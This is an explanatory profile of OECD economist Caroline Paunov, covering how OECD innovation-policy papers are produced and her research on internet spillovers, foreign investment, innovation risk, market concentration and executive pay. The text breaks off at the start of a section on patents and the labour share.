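# Caroline Paunov, OECD economist of innovation and digital technology policy

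## Who is Caroline Paunov, and what does she do at the OECD?

Caroline Paunov is a senior economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body where mostly rich countries compare and discuss policy. She heads the secretariat of the OECD Working Party on Innovation and Technology Policy (TIP), a standing group of national policy delegates and experts. The secretariat's OECD staff prepare the group's research, papers and meetings.

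Economists know her mainly for studies of how trade, the internet and corruption affect innovation in individual firms, many of them in developing countries. Government officials are more likely to know her from the comparative policy papers that she and her colleagues write for TIP. *Caroline Paunov* on RePEc, an online index of economics research, places her among the top 5% of authors on one measure of citations. EconPapers' *Details about Caroline Paunov*, which is built on the same index, lists 185 citations for a 2016 article with Valentina Rollo on the internet and innovation in developing countries, and no more than 23 for any of her papers in an OECD series. But ministries are the main audience for the OECD series, and citation counts are a poor guide to whether a ministry used a paper.

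Paunov's most recent biography, the OECD's *Caroline Paunov*, lists a BA and MA from Oxford, an MSc from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and a PhD in economics from the University of London. An older one, the World Bank's *Caroline Paunov*, also mentions earlier work for the World Bank and the United Nations, and projects for the public sectors of Brazil, Spain and Germany. Neither dates these posts or names the London college.

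Paunov probably moved to the OECD around 2010 or 2011, judging by the dates of her papers. The earliest on her EconPapers list is a 2008 World Bank working paper on foreign investment in Chilean services, which she wrote with Ana Margarida Fernandes. The two published a second World Bank paper in 2009, then published through the OECD Development Centre in 2010. In 2011 Paunov published alone in the series of the OECD directorate where she now works. These dates are only a rough guide, because a paper can appear in the series of a co-author's employer, and she and Fernandes published another World Bank paper as late as 2012.

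### The directorate, the committee and the working party

Paunov works in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, one of the directorates into which the OECD divides its permanent staff. The directorate serves bodies including the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP), on which member governments sit. According to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy* (2023), the OECD founded CSTP in 1972 to improve co-operation between governments in this field. CSTP set up TIP in 1993 and still oversees it, along with groups on subjects such as biotechnology and research statistics.

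TIP's members are government officials responsible for science, technology and innovation, and they meet twice a year, according to the OECD meeting note *Partnerships for climate action and biodiversity* (2024). Slides the OECD presented in Tokyo (2026) also list experts from universities and industry. The group's remit has widened. In 2008, its mandate was to advise on policies for productivity, the spread of knowledge, and sustainable growth and employment (OECD, *Progress Report on the Activities of the Working Party*, 2008). By 2024, its stated aim also included a "sustainable, inclusive and resilient future".

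The working party's delegates elect a chair and vice-chairs. In April 2024 the chair was Göran Marklund, deputy director general of the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. Paunov heads only the working party's staff, although her speaker page at ITIF, a Washington think tank, lists her as head of the working party itself.

The OECD's 2023 evaluation found that more officials travelled from their capitals for TIP than for two of its sister groups. It also found that a small fraction of CSTP's output accounted for most of the policy changes the committee had contributed to. This influential work covered statistics, research tax incentives, "mission-oriented" policies (programmes built around a stated public goal) and reviews of national innovation systems. Most of the projects Paunov has led fall outside those areas.

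### How a TIP project becomes a paper

Governments first agree on a topic. TIP works in two-year programmes, and the OECD's 2008 progress report gives the fullest account of how delegates decide what goes into them. CSTP delegates set priorities for the coming period, and TIP delegates then discussed them at their June meeting. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Japan led a project on open innovation, and a steering group of interested delegates helped the secretariat design another on the impact of public research. Details may have changed since 2008, but later papers follow the same outline.

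One of them came out of the 2019-20 project on knowledge co-creation, the joint production of innovation by industry, researchers and sometimes civil society. In *Knowledge co-creation in the 21st century*, Kreiling and Paunov (2021) thank a steering group of eleven countries and draw on 13 case studies. They also use material from a virtual workshop, a peer exchange on the case studies and a webinar, all from 2020. The secretariat wrote the text, and delegates commented on the work at meetings in December 2019 and December 2020.

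A restricted draft on green innovation shows that middle stage in more detail. In *What is special about green innovation?*, Paunov, Planes-Satorra and colleagues (2024) asked delegates to suggest experts for interviews and promised a revised version for the December meeting. The draft is dated 10 June 2024, eight days before the meeting opened on 18 June, which is a short time for a ministry to form a view on a paper of some forty pages. CSTP had been urged in the previous year's evaluation to distribute its documents earlier.

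The last step is declassification, the decision to make a restricted document public. CSTP approved the co-creation paper on 3 June 2021 by written procedure, without a debate in a meeting. The secretariat then prepared it for publication, a year and a half after delegates had first commented.

The OECD describes Paunov as convenor and adviser to 120 country delegates and experts. Her influence seems to lie mostly in the drafting, including how a paper frames the agreed topic, what evidence it uses, whom the secretariat invites to a workshop, and which recommendations go to the delegates. The delegates choose the topics, supply many of the cases and comment on drafts, and governments meeting as the CSTP decide whether to release the paper. This division of work is inferred from the papers' descriptions of how they were produced, and day-to-day practice surely involves more bargaining than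 those descriptions show.

### Whose views are they?

This procedure makes it hard to treat a given sentence as Paunov's opinion. Her journal articles are the easiest to attribute, since she and her co-authors are responsible for them. She wrote nine of the fifteen listed on EconPapers with Fernandes or Maria Bas, an economist at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. She has studied foreign investment, import competition and the survival of innovating firms with Fernandes, and trade reform in India and Ecuador, the pay of American executives and the effects of El Niño on firms with Bas.

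OECD economists often use a disclaimer to separate their opinions from the organisation's. In the lecture slides *AI, human capital and productivity*, Calvino (2026), another OECD economist, describes the views as personal and not attributable to the OECD or its member countries. Such a notice protects the organisation from being bound by its staff's views, but readers cannot tell from it which of several co-authors holds a view or how much colleagues' comments shaped the text.

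Papers that a committee has released need more caution as evidence of Paunov's own views. Much of her TIP work appears in the OECD's Policy Papers series, which the library page for *Knowledge co-creation in the 21st century* describes as reports declassified by an OECD committee. These papers usually name their authors, but the recommended citation for the flagship *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025* lists the OECD as author (OECD, 2025). Its acknowledgements credit chapter 3 to Paunov, Sandra Planes-Satorra and Luke Mackle, and chapter 7 to Paunov, Douglas Robinson, Planes-Satorra and Isabella López Trejos. Three senior members of the directorate reviewed every chapter, delegates commented, and CSTP approved the book on 19 September 2025. A sentence in it may therefore reflect Paunov's view, a colleague's view, or wording that all the governments could accept.

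Paunov has written for many years, in journals as well as OECD papers and with different co-authors, about who takes part in innovation and who gains from it. Arguments that recur in this way are better evidence of what she thinks.

### From inclusive growth to frontier technology

That interest was also the subject of her first large assignment. *Dr Caroline Paunov*, an early biography from Gender Summit, lists her as manager of the OECD project "Innovation for Inclusive Growth". Inclusive growth is economic growth that people across society can contribute to and benefit from. Paunov was the sole author of a 2013 discussion of the policy issues. In 2017 she and Planes-Satorra, her most frequent co-author on OECD papers, published lessons from case studies in several countries.

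The OECD's 2025 chapter *Expanding the benefits of investments in science, technology and innovation* breaks the idea into four parts. People gain directly when they can afford and use a new product. They gain or lose indirectly when innovation changes the demand for their skills or the return on their assets. They take part directly by working in research or contributing to a citizen science project, and indirectly through investment decisions, public consultations and purchases. A policy can improve one part and worsen another. For example, funding leading laboratories and firms may bring a breakthrough sooner but widen the gap with weaker regions. Paunov and her co-authors treat this as a trade-off to manage and do not ask governments to stop backing the leaders.

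In the same period she led work on national intellectual property systems, mainly in emerging economies, and on what public research contributes to innovation. The work on public research continued in TIP's 2017-18 programme. The Greek government's summary, GSRI's *TIP (Working Party on Innovation and Technology Policies)* (2021), lists its outputs: a database on how countries govern public research, a study of patents from universities and public research centres in 35 OECD countries and China, and a study of the social sciences based on where people move to work. The two studies complement each other because patent counts miss the knowledge that reaches firms through the people they hire, which is probably the main route for a discipline that produces few patents.

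The other half of that programme concerned digital and open innovation. Paunov worked on it mainly with Dominique Guellec, a head of division in the directorate (Russo and Pavone, 2017, *WPTIP 1993-2017*). Their 2017 paper argues that digital innovation, meaning new products and processes based on software code and data, raises top incomes. They followed it with a policy paper in 2018. The undated World Bank biography describes Paunov as head of the secretariat and lists digital innovation and public research as her current work. These topics match the 2017-18 programme, which suggests that she held the post by about then.

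Co-creation was on the programme for 2019-20, which the pandemic disrupted. Kreiling and Paunov distinguish co-creation from ordinary knowledge exchange, in which a university produces an idea and a company licenses it. They conclude that the benefits of successful projects outweigh the initial cost of co-ordinating the partners, so governments should support the projects most likely to succeed, preferably with industry sharing the cost. The 13 case studies provide good evidence of how projects run into trouble, for instance over who owns jointly developed data. They provide weaker evidence of the size of the benefit, because there is no comparison group to show what the same partners would have achieved separately.

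*How did COVID-19 shape co-creation?*, a 2022 paper by Muthu de Silva, Schmidt and colleagues, examined 30 international initiatives through structured interviews. De Silva, of Birkbeck, University of London, has remained Paunov's main collaborator on co-creation, and the two published an article with Federica Rossi in *Research Policy* in 2026. Paunov also wrote two papers with Planes-Satorra in 2021 on science and innovation policy during and after the pandemic. The CSTP evaluation counted the committee's COVID-19 briefs among the products whose contribution to policy was less explicit.

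Paunov then turned to green innovation. In 2023 she published a paper with de Silva, Planes-Satorra and Patricia Peñalosa on what universities contribute to it. In a draft paper from June 2024, she and her colleagues examined how green innovation differs from other innovation. One difference they gave is that polluters do not pay the full cost of pollution, so buyers have too little reason to choose a cleaner product that costs more. They compared electric vehicles, already a mature technology with a substantial market, with green hydrogen and low-carbon steel, which were not yet available at commercial scale. They therefore wanted governments to do more to create demand, for example by requiring a share of low-carbon steel in public works. The final version, *What is unique about green innovation?* (Paunov, Rochell and colleagues, 2025), was published as a working paper and added batteries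 to the comparison.

She is currently working on the TIP project for 2025-26, "Frontier technology development and diffusion". According to the OECD, she also experiments with large language models as a tool for policy work. She does this with Jan Einhoff, with whom she published two papers in 2025 that use language-processing software to compare countries' policies.

Her post does not appear to have changed in 2026. The biography that names the 2025-26 project still lists her as head of the TIP secretariat, and her EconPapers author record, last updated on 29 January 2026, still lists her at the directorate. The EconPapers record is weaker evidence because it uses the directorate's old name, which had "Industry" in place of "Innovation".

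## What did her research on firms find about who gains from innovation?

Paunov and her co-authors mostly found that the average firm gains from new technology and foreign investment, but some firms gain much more than others. Productive firms benefited from the spread of the internet, while weak ones hardly did. Factories with several products could launch a new one more safely than those with only one. The clearest exception is foreign investment in Chilean services, which gave weaker manufacturers a chance to catch up.

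### How the studies compare firms

Most of this research begins with a survey or census of thousands of firms. The authors then run regressions, which estimate how an outcome such as productivity changes with one factor while holding other recorded factors constant. In effect, they compare firms of similar size, age and ownership that differ in, for example, how widely their industry has adopted email.

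Such a comparison can mislead because firms also differ in ways that surveys do not record. For example, a gifted manager may bring in new technology and also raise sales for unrelated reasons. When the data follow the same firms over several years, researchers can add "fixed effects", which compare each firm with itself at other dates and so remove the influence of anything permanent about it. Fixed effects do not help if the manager arrived partway through those years. One remedy is an instrumental variable, which shifts the factor under study but affects the outcome only through that factor. No statistical test can fully establish that second condition, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible.

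### Which firms catch up?

Foreign companies invested heavily in Latin American services during the 1990s, including services sold to other businesses. In *Foreign direct investment in services and manufacturing productivity*, Fernandes and Paunov (2012) asked whether this investment made Chilean manufacturers more productive. Foreign owners might improve a service, lower its price or pass on know-how to the factories that bought it. Fernandes and Paunov measured total factor productivity, the output a firm produces beyond what its measured inputs explain.

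Using firm fixed effects and instrumental variables, they attributed 7% of the rise in manufacturers' productivity to foreign investment in the services they used. An earlier version, Fernandes and Paunov (2008), *Foreign direct investment in services and manufacturing productivity growth*, covered 1992 to 2004 and put the share at almost 5%. It gave more weight to investment in the services that a plant used heavily, so plants in the same industry could differ in exposure.

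The main weakness is that plants choose how many services to buy. Those that buy a lot may be modern plants that would have grown quickly anyway, and the result depends on how well the instruments deal with this. Chile in the 1990s may also be a poor guide to other places and periods. Bénétrix, Pallan and Panizza (2026), in *The Elusive Link Between FDI and Economic Growth*, found that foreign investment and local strengths such as human capital reinforced each other's effect on growth in developing economies in data from the 1970s and 1980s, but that this pattern has largely disappeared since. Their evidence concerns whole countries and does not contradict a result for Chilean factories, but it is a reason not to generalise from that result.

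Fernandes and Paunov also found that the investment helped lagging firms catch up with industry leaders. In her best-known article, Paunov found nearly the opposite for the internet.

In that article, Paunov and Rollo (2016), *Has the Internet Fostered Inclusive Innovation in the Developing World?*, the authors used 50,013 firm observations from 117 developing and emerging countries between 2006 and 2011. They were looking for spillovers, which are benefits that reach a firm because other firms are online. A company without email might still hear of a new technique at a trade association meeting, or hire someone who learned it elsewhere. The main regression, set out in a 2014 working paper of the same title by Paunov and Rollo, has this form:

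firm's outcome = β × industry's internet use + firm's characteristics + industry effect + country-year effect + error

Industry internet use is the percentage of other firms in the same industry and country that email their clients and suppliers. Leaving out the firm itself prevents its own success from raising the figure. The industry effect accounts for differences found everywhere, such as chemical companies tending to be more technologically advanced than garment makers. The country-year effect removes the influence of national booms and policies. That leaves differences such as those in textiles, where the share of firms using email ranged from 21% in Nigeria to 100% in Peru.

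With all the controls included, β is 0.006 for the logarithm of sales per worker, so each extra percentage point of email use in an industry goes with about 0.6% more sales per worker. A typical difference between industries (one standard deviation, or 27 points) implies roughly 18% more. Paunov and Rollo describe the same effect as a move from the 50th to the 54th percentile of productivity, which looks small because the gaps between firms across 117 countries are so large. They also find that the same difference in email use raised ownership of quality certificates by 3% and of patents by 5%, effects they call modest.

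They expected firms with few other sources of knowledge to gain most, and on average they did. The estimated gain was 0.8% per point for firms in smaller towns and cities, compared with 0.5% for those in capitals and cities of more than a million people. It was 0.6% for non-exporters and 0.3% for exporters. Small firms, however, gained no more than large ones.

Gains varied widely around these averages. Paunov and Rollo used quantile regression, which estimates the effect separately at different points of the productivity range. The gains were very low up to about the 35th percentile, then rose steadily and levelled off around the 70th. The advantage of non-exporters came almost entirely from the most productive among them. Paunov and Rollo explained this by "absorptive capacity", a firm's ability to use knowledge from outside. In a post for the World Bank, they warned that differences in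 this ability could create a new "digital divide", and they wanted governments to help firms both join online networks and use them.

The evidence for a spillover is suggestive but not conclusive. As Paunov and Rollo argue, a single firm can hardly change its industry's email use, but something else may have affected the whole industry. For example, if large foreign buyers moved into Peruvian textiles, they could have brought both email and higher productivity, and neither the industry effect nor the country-year effect would remove their influence. To test for this, Paunov and Rollo added industry averages for exports, foreign ownership and other characteristics. The estimate fell only slightly, to 0.5% per point, which suggests that the characteristics they could measure don't explain most of the effect.

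The result for weak firms should also be read with caution. Quantile regression shows that the leading firms are further ahead in well-connected industries, but it does not follow individual firms. Absorptive capacity is only one possible reason for their larger lead. Productive firms may also find it easier to borrow money for new machines.

Later research supports the general finding that the internet helps, but does not confirm any single estimate of how much. Hjort and Tian (2024) reviewed the literature in *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries* and found sizeable economic effects in many settings, but the estimates varied widely by place, outcome and type of connection.

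One possible reason lagging firms gain from foreign-owned services but not from the internet is that a factory can buy a better phone line or bank loan ready-made, but has to find, understand and adapt what it learns online. This is only a guess, since the two studies cover different countries and measure productivity differently.

### When innovation puts a firm at risk

A firm that can use new knowledge may still lose money on it. In *The Risks of Innovation*, Fernandes and Paunov (2015) found that Chilean factories that launched new products were less likely to close only if they kept several sources of revenue or faced lower market risk. Innovators with a single product were more likely to close.

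The data came from a census of manufacturing plants with more than ten employees. In a 2012 version covering 1996 to 2003, Fernandes and Paunov counted a plant as innovating if it sold a product it had not sold before, even if other companies already made it. About 13% of plants did so in an average year. This definition suits Chile, where most innovation was this modest and few plants did formal research. It also relies on sales records, while many earlier studies asked managers whether they considered themselves innovative.

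After five years, 71% of innovating plants were still open, against 55% of the others. That gap is a raw comparison and partly reflects the fact that larger and more productive plants survive longer. To allow for this, the authors estimated a hazard model, which gives the chance that a plant closes in a particular year if it has survived until then:

closure rate = baseline rate × exp(β × innovation + plant's characteristics)

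A negative β means that innovation lowers the risk of closure by the same proportion at every age. The authors estimated β separately for different kinds of innovator and found that only multi-product plants and "cautious" innovators had a lower risk of closure. A cautious plant might add a product without dropping an old one, or launch it on a small scale. A plant that replaces its only product depends on the new one for all its revenue.

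Here too, cause and effect are hard to separate. A single-product plant may try something new because its existing product is already failing, and may then close because of that product rather than the innovation. The authors checked their results with plant fixed effects and instrumental variables. They also accounted for plants that appear to have closed only because they shrank below the census's size limit.

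The finding helps explain why small producers so often avoid innovation. Fernandes and Paunov pointed out that a small plant may be unable to innovate in the safer way, because that requires maintaining a wide range of products. They thought governments might help firms cope with failed innovations, as long as the help did not encourage recklessness. They also noted that an innovator's failure is not necessarily a loss to the economy, because a larger company may take up its idea.

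Corruption may also make innovation harder for some firms than for others. A large company that has to bribe an official for a certificate can spread the cost over more sales than a small one can. Paunov studied this in *Corruption's asymmetric impacts on firm innovation* (2016), which followed her 2014 working paper on how corruption "hinders equal opportunities for firms" in intellectual property. The working paper used the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, as the internet study did. The effect of corruption is hard to measure with such data because managers have good reason to hide bribes, and corrupt countries often have other problems that discourage innovation. Economists also disagree about whether bribery obstructs innovation or helps firms get round bad rules. A 2024 review in *Research Policy*, listed by the citation index CitEc as citing Paunov, tried to reconcile the two positions.

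Firms also face risks unrelated to their own decisions. In *Riders on the storm* (2025), Bas and Paunov studied how firms handle production and market conditions during El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. Weather is easier to study than email or bribery in one respect, because firms cannot cause it. But a flood can damage a factory, delay its suppliers and impoverish its customers at once, so it is hard to tell which of these reduced the factory's output.

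### Three meanings of inclusive innovation

Paunov's policy writing addresses the same inequalities more broadly. Her *Innovation and Inclusive Development* (2013) covers cheap products for poor people, inventions by poor communities, and productivity gaps between firms in the same country. The paper drew on background documents by two other researchers, and one chapter came from joint work with Rollo and Verena Weber. Paunov credited Guellec with "substantial guiding advice".

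"Inclusive innovation" can mean that a new product serves poorer users. Economists call such products "frugal" when they are simpler and cheaper than the standard version. Mobile phones have also helped poorer users, although they were not designed for the poor. In a study that Paunov and Rollo cite, Muto and Yamano (2009) found that mobile networks helped Ugandan farmers sell perishable crops, and that farmers far from towns benefited more.

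The term can also mean that excluded people and firms do the innovating themselves. Paunov and Rollo use it mainly in this sense, because few firms innovate in many developing countries. They tested it on 1,557 informal businesses in seven countries. These businesses operate outside official registration and had fewer than two workers on average. Those in sectors where more firms used mobile phones had higher sales and were more likely to invest in machinery. Buying a machine is a modest form of innovation, but it may be the most realistic one for such small businesses.

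The gains from innovation can also spread beyond the innovator, as when lagging Chilean manufacturers benefited from foreign investment in services. Paunov and Rollo proposed encouraging this with business intelligence platforms, which search the internet for scientific and technical information relevant to a particular company. Based on their findings, weak firms would need help to use the results.

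Distinguishing these meanings is useful because a policy can achieve one and miss the others. A multinational may sell a cheap water filter to poor households without any of them becoming innovators, and a village inventor may prosper without the neighbours benefiting.

*Inclusive innovation policies* (2017), by Planes-Satorra and Paunov, examines what governments were doing about this. It uses case studies, which, like those on co-creation, are better evidence of how a programme runs than of how much it achieves.

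Ciarli, Savona and Thorpe, who cite both policy papers, argue that inclusion may conflict in the short term with structural change, the movement of workers and resources into more productive activities. A government might have to choose between innovation that includes more people but changes the economy less, and disruptive innovation that leaves many of them without work. Paunov and Rollo's results suggest a similar conflict. If productive firms gain most from the internet, promoting it may raise average productivity but also widen the gap between firms.

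### What other economists cite

Other researchers have cited the firm studies far more than the policy papers. The table gives citation counts from CitEc on 4 November 2026 and EconPapers on 5 November. Some of CitEc's figures are higher because it combines the versions of a paper when it identifies them as the same work.

| Work | EconPapers | CitEc |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and inclusive innovation (2016) | 185 | 185 |
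| Foreign investment in Chilean services (2012) | 179 | 177 |
| Corruption and firm innovation (2016) | 131 | 130 |
| Innovation and firm survival (2015) | 73 | 85 |
| Digital innovation and income (2017) | 46 | 55 |
| Innovation and inclusive development (2013) | 23 | 19 |
| Firms and El Niño (2025) | 10 | 10 |
| Inclusive innovation case studies (2017) | 5 | 5 |

The first four articles account for 56% of the 1,028 citations that CitEc credits to Paunov. Her 2017 paper with Guellec on digital innovation and income has less than a third as many citations as the internet article. This may be partly because the internet article first appeared as a working paper in December 2014, almost three years earlier.

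Much of the recent work that cites her studies similar questions in other countries, especially China, where several teams have studied how opening up services affects manufacturers. A 2025 article on Zambia examines whether informal firms adopt digital technology after formal firms do, a question close to the one Paunov and Rollo asked about mobile phones.

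## How does she argue that digital innovation raises top incomes?

Paunov and Dominique Guellec argue that software and data allow a few firms to capture whole markets, and that most of the extra profit goes to shareholders, top executives and some key employees. These people already have high incomes, so inequality grows. Digital innovation also makes markets riskier, and investors and executives want more money for bearing the risk. Paunov and Guellec add these effects to the usual explanations of inequality, which include globalisation, the growth of finance, machines that replace unskilled workers, and weaker trade unions.

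They start from estimates by the economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, in which the top 1% of Americans receive almost twice as much income as the whole bottom half. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, also using US tax records, estimate a much smaller rise in the top 1%'s share than Piketty, Saez and Zucman do, largely because they allocate income missing from tax returns differently. If Auten and Splinter are right, there is less inequality for digital innovation to explain.

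### Authorship

Paunov and Guellec (2017) set out the argument in *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income*, a draft dated 23 February and written for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. In November they issued a revised version under the same title as an NBER working paper, with Guellec's name first (Guellec and Paunov, 2017). The version published as a book chapter lists only Guellec as author (Guellec, 2021). A note on its first page credits Paunov as co-author of the working paper and adds that the working paper contains most of the chapter's research and ideas, but gives no reason for the change in authorship.

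### How one firm takes a market

Economists call an idea "non-rival" because using it, unlike eating an apple, leaves just as much for everyone else. Until recently most ideas came in physical products, such as books or cars, and each copy cost money to make and deliver. With computers and the internet, code and data can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost. Guellec and Paunov called this "digital non-rivalry" in the November paper.

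This produces very large economies of scale. Suppose a product costs 10 million to develop and each unit costs 50 to make. The average cost is 150 if the firm sells 100,000 units and 51 if it sells 10 million. If the product is software that costs nothing to copy, the average falls from 100 to 1. The software firm can charge 2 and serve new customers immediately, while the maker of the physical product loses money on any sale below 50 and needs factories before it can supply everyone.

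The best offer can therefore win most of a market even if it is only slightly better than the next one. Economists call this a winner-take-all market. Several things help the winner stay ahead. A social network is more useful when more people are on it, customers trust a familiar brand, and a search engine with more users collects more data to improve with. Globalisation increases how much the winner can earn. Differences in taste make a single winner less likely, because they leave room for several products.

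The winner can raise its prices or pay its suppliers less. This earns it a market rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Paunov and Guellec accept some rents, because nobody would spend 10 million on development if competitors could immediately push the price down to the cost of a copy. They are concerned about rents that exceed what innovation requires or that come from blocking competitors.

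Some evidence suggests that digital markets are concentrated. In 2012 the four largest US providers of online marketplaces for businesses had 34% of their industry's sales, compared with 5.6% for the top four in wholesale trade. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a narrow industry usually looks more concentrated than a broad one. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom Paunov and Guellec cite, found that after the mid-1990s concentration rose in industries that used information technology heavily. But their data cover only companies listed on the stock market, which leaves out private firms and many foreign ones. An American carmaker may have a large share of the sales in such data and still face strong competition from Japanese firms.

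The evidence linking innovation directly to top incomes is weaker. In 13 OECD countries, patenting and the income share of the top 1% both grew slowly from 1987 and faster from the mid-1990s. Trade and share prices also grew quickly in those years, so the matching trends do not show that innovation raised top incomes. Comparing countries by business spending on research and development (R&D) gives a mixed result, as the authors acknowledge. The top 1% gained a great deal in the United States, Britain, Australia and Norway, but only modestly in Denmark, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, where businesses also spent heavily on R&D. National policies may explain the difference. R&D spending is also a poor measure of digital innovation, since it includes work on drugs and engines.

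### Cheap entry and the price of risk

Software also makes it cheaper to challenge the winner. A start-up can rent computing power and sell online without building a factory or a network of shops. Guellec put this into a simple model in an appendix to the chapter. A firm innovates only if it expects to sell more than a minimum number of units:

minimum sales = (research cost + launch cost) / (price − cost per unit)

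In the example above, suppose that 6 million of the 10 million pays for research and 4 million for the launch, meaning a factory and marketing. If each unit costs the firm 50 and sells for 150, the firm has to sell 100,000 units to break even. If the launch and the units cost nothing, it has to sell only 40,000. The same reasoning explains why software firms release frequent small updates. An early release is worthwhile if the customers it wins from competitors bring in more than the cost of another launch. Because the model takes prices and customer numbers as given, it can explain why more firms try to enter but not why one of them captures the market.

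More entry means more creative destruction, the replacement of existing products and firms by new ones. In an ordinary market a better competitor takes some of a firm's customers, but in a winner-take-all market it may take nearly all of them. Paunov and Guellec therefore think a market can have both high concentration and high turnover. One firm can dominate now and a different one ten years later. While a firm is dominant, it has little reason to cut its prices, because a radically better product would displace it whatever it charged.

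Paunov and Guellec argue that investors facing this risk want a higher average return, or risk premium. In standard finance theory, however, investors should need a premium only for risks that affect the whole stock market, because someone who owns shares in both the old winner and the new one loses little when one displaces the other. The usual measure of market-wide risk is beta, which is above 1 for shares that swing more than the market. They report betas above 1 for the internet, computer and biotechnology industries, and below 1 for food processing and tobacco. That supports a premium for technology shares, but the cause may be that technology sales depend more on the business cycle. In a regression in the draft, industries with more turnover among firms did not have clearly higher profits.

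A risk premium is also hard to distinguish from a rent. The authors point to the growing gap between corporate profits and interest rates as a sign of rents, but a higher risk premium would widen the gap too. The distinction matters for policy because investors wouldn't invest without the premium, while part of a rent could disappear without reducing innovation.

Established firms can also limit the danger to themselves by buying challengers, as Google did with YouTube and Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp. The easier such purchases are, the smaller the premium investors need for the risk that a dominant firm will lose to a challenger. In the November paper, Guellec and Paunov gave more attention to firms' defences, which also include keeping data from competitors and making it hard for customers to switch. They concluded that the forces favouring concentration had so far been stronger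 than those favouring competition, but that technology, business strategy and government policy could change this.

### Who receives the gains

Shareholders receive what remains after a firm has paid its staff, suppliers and lenders, so they get most of an unusually large profit. Whether this increases inequality depends on who the shareholders are. Gans, Leigh and colleagues (2019) point out that high prices hurt people as consumers but help them as shareholders. They found that the top fifth of Americans consumed about as much as the bottom 60% in 2016 but owned far more corporate equity.

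Executives gain because their decisions have larger consequences when a slightly better product can win the whole market. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained the earnings of star athletes and entertainers in a similar way. Boards also find it hard to judge managers' ability and effort, so they offer shares and bonuses that depend on results. These and other payments beyond salary rose from slightly more than half of US executives' pay in 1992 to more than three quarters in 2014. Some key employees also benefit. US software firms with the largest potential gains from innovation pay more for star programmers.

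Most workers are easier to replace, so even a very profitable firm can usually hire them at the going wage. It can also outsource services such as cleaning and security to another company, whose staff have no claim on the firm's profits. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found that German firms outsourced such work partly to avoid sharing rents with the people who did it.

Creative destruction also allows newcomers to displace people at the top. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found more upward mobility in US states where innovation contributed more to growth. An economy can therefore have both a widening gap between rich and poor and more turnover among the rich.

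### Concentration and executive pay

Paunov tested the last part of the argument with Maria Bas, using data on listed US companies from 1992 to 2013. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. Four firms with 25% each give an index of 0.25. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.52. Bas and Paunov used a normalised version, which runs from 0 for equal firms to 1 for a monopoly. Their main regression has this form:

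executive's pay = β × last year's concentration + γ × last year's creative destruction + controls + executive-firm effect + year effect + error

The executive-firm effect is a fixed effect for each executive at a given company. The table gives the estimates Paunov and Guellec reported in February 2017.

| Outcome | Concentration coefficient (β) | Standard error | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, all executives | 0.593 | 0.170 | 12,312 executives |
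| Pay, chief executives | 0.934 | 0.253 | 12,164 executives in total |
| Pay, other executives | 0.496 | 0.184 | same sample |
| Fixed salary only | 0.009 | 0.136 | 12,312 executives |
| Company profits | 0.333 | 0.112 | 1,404 firms |
| Company wages | −0.026 | 0.236 | 435 firms |

The first estimate uses 55,582 observations. If pay is measured in logarithms, as is usual in such work, a 0.1 rise in the index goes with about 6% more pay for executives in general and 10% more for chief executives. None of the increase comes from fixed salaries, which fits the idea that executives share in the profits.

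The result for wages is much less certain. Few listed companies report what they pay their workers, so the estimate is based on only 435 firms, and the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.49 and 0.44. Because that range includes both zero and the coefficient for profits, the data are consistent with workers gaining nothing or gaining as much as shareholders.

In the November version, the authors measured concentration by the sales share of the largest 5% of firms in an industry, and risk by share price volatility. Concentration was still associated with higher pay for chief executives (0.650), but the estimate for other executives (0.335) was no longer statistically significant. In the 2021 chapter, which uses the same measures, the coefficient for profits is 0.181 and only weakly significant.

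The February draft connects executives to the top 1% by comparing annual growth rates. The income of the top 1% moved more closely with average executive pay (a correlation of 0.64) than the income of the middle 40% did (0.47). The comparison covers only about twenty annual changes, and a rising stock market would increase both top incomes and executive pay.

Bas and Paunov published the study of executives as a journal article, *Do US top executives benefit from market concentration?*, in 2023. They again found higher executive pay and higher returns to investors in concentrated markets, but no increase in the average worker's wage. The best-paid and most experienced chief executives gained most. The link was stronger in IT and R&D-intensive industries, as the argument about digital innovation predicts. They found no sign that corporate governance quality or share price trends explained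 the extra pay.

Firm size is another possible explanation, because large companies pay their managers more and concentrated markets tend to contain large companies. Bas and Paunov also found that larger firms pay more, but that the pay gap between larger and smaller firms is narrower in concentrated markets.

Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout (2026), in *Manager Pay Inequality and Market Power*, tried to separate the two explanations with a model of how firms compete and hire. In the model, a better manager makes a firm more productive. The firm can use the gain to sell more (the size effect) or to keep a larger margin between price and cost (the market-power effect). The authors fitted the model to US listed companies outside finance and property for 1994 to 2019. They attribute 45.2% of the chief executive pay it predicts to market power and the rest to size. Predicted pay is about two thirds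 of actual pay, so market power accounts for 29.8% of actual pay. For the top-ranked managers in 2019, market power accounts for 80.3% of predicted pay.

This is good evidence that market power raises executive pay, and it shows that firm size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for Paunov and Guellec's argument as a whole, because Bao and colleagues do not identify digital innovation as the source of the market power. They find that pay rose mainly because managers' ability came to matter more for production. Digital technology could be one reason for that, but they do not test this. The exact percentages also depend on their model's assumptions about competition and how firms and managers are matched.

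### Patents and the labour share

If owners and executives take more of the gains, workers should receive a smaller part of the value that their industry produces. Paunov examined this labour share with Stefano Baruffaldi, using data from 27 OECD countries between 1995 and 2011. They asked whether, when a country patents more, the labour share falls further in industries that rely heavily on patents than in those that do not:

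labour share = β × (national patenting × industry's patent intensity) + controls + country-year effect + industry-year effect + error

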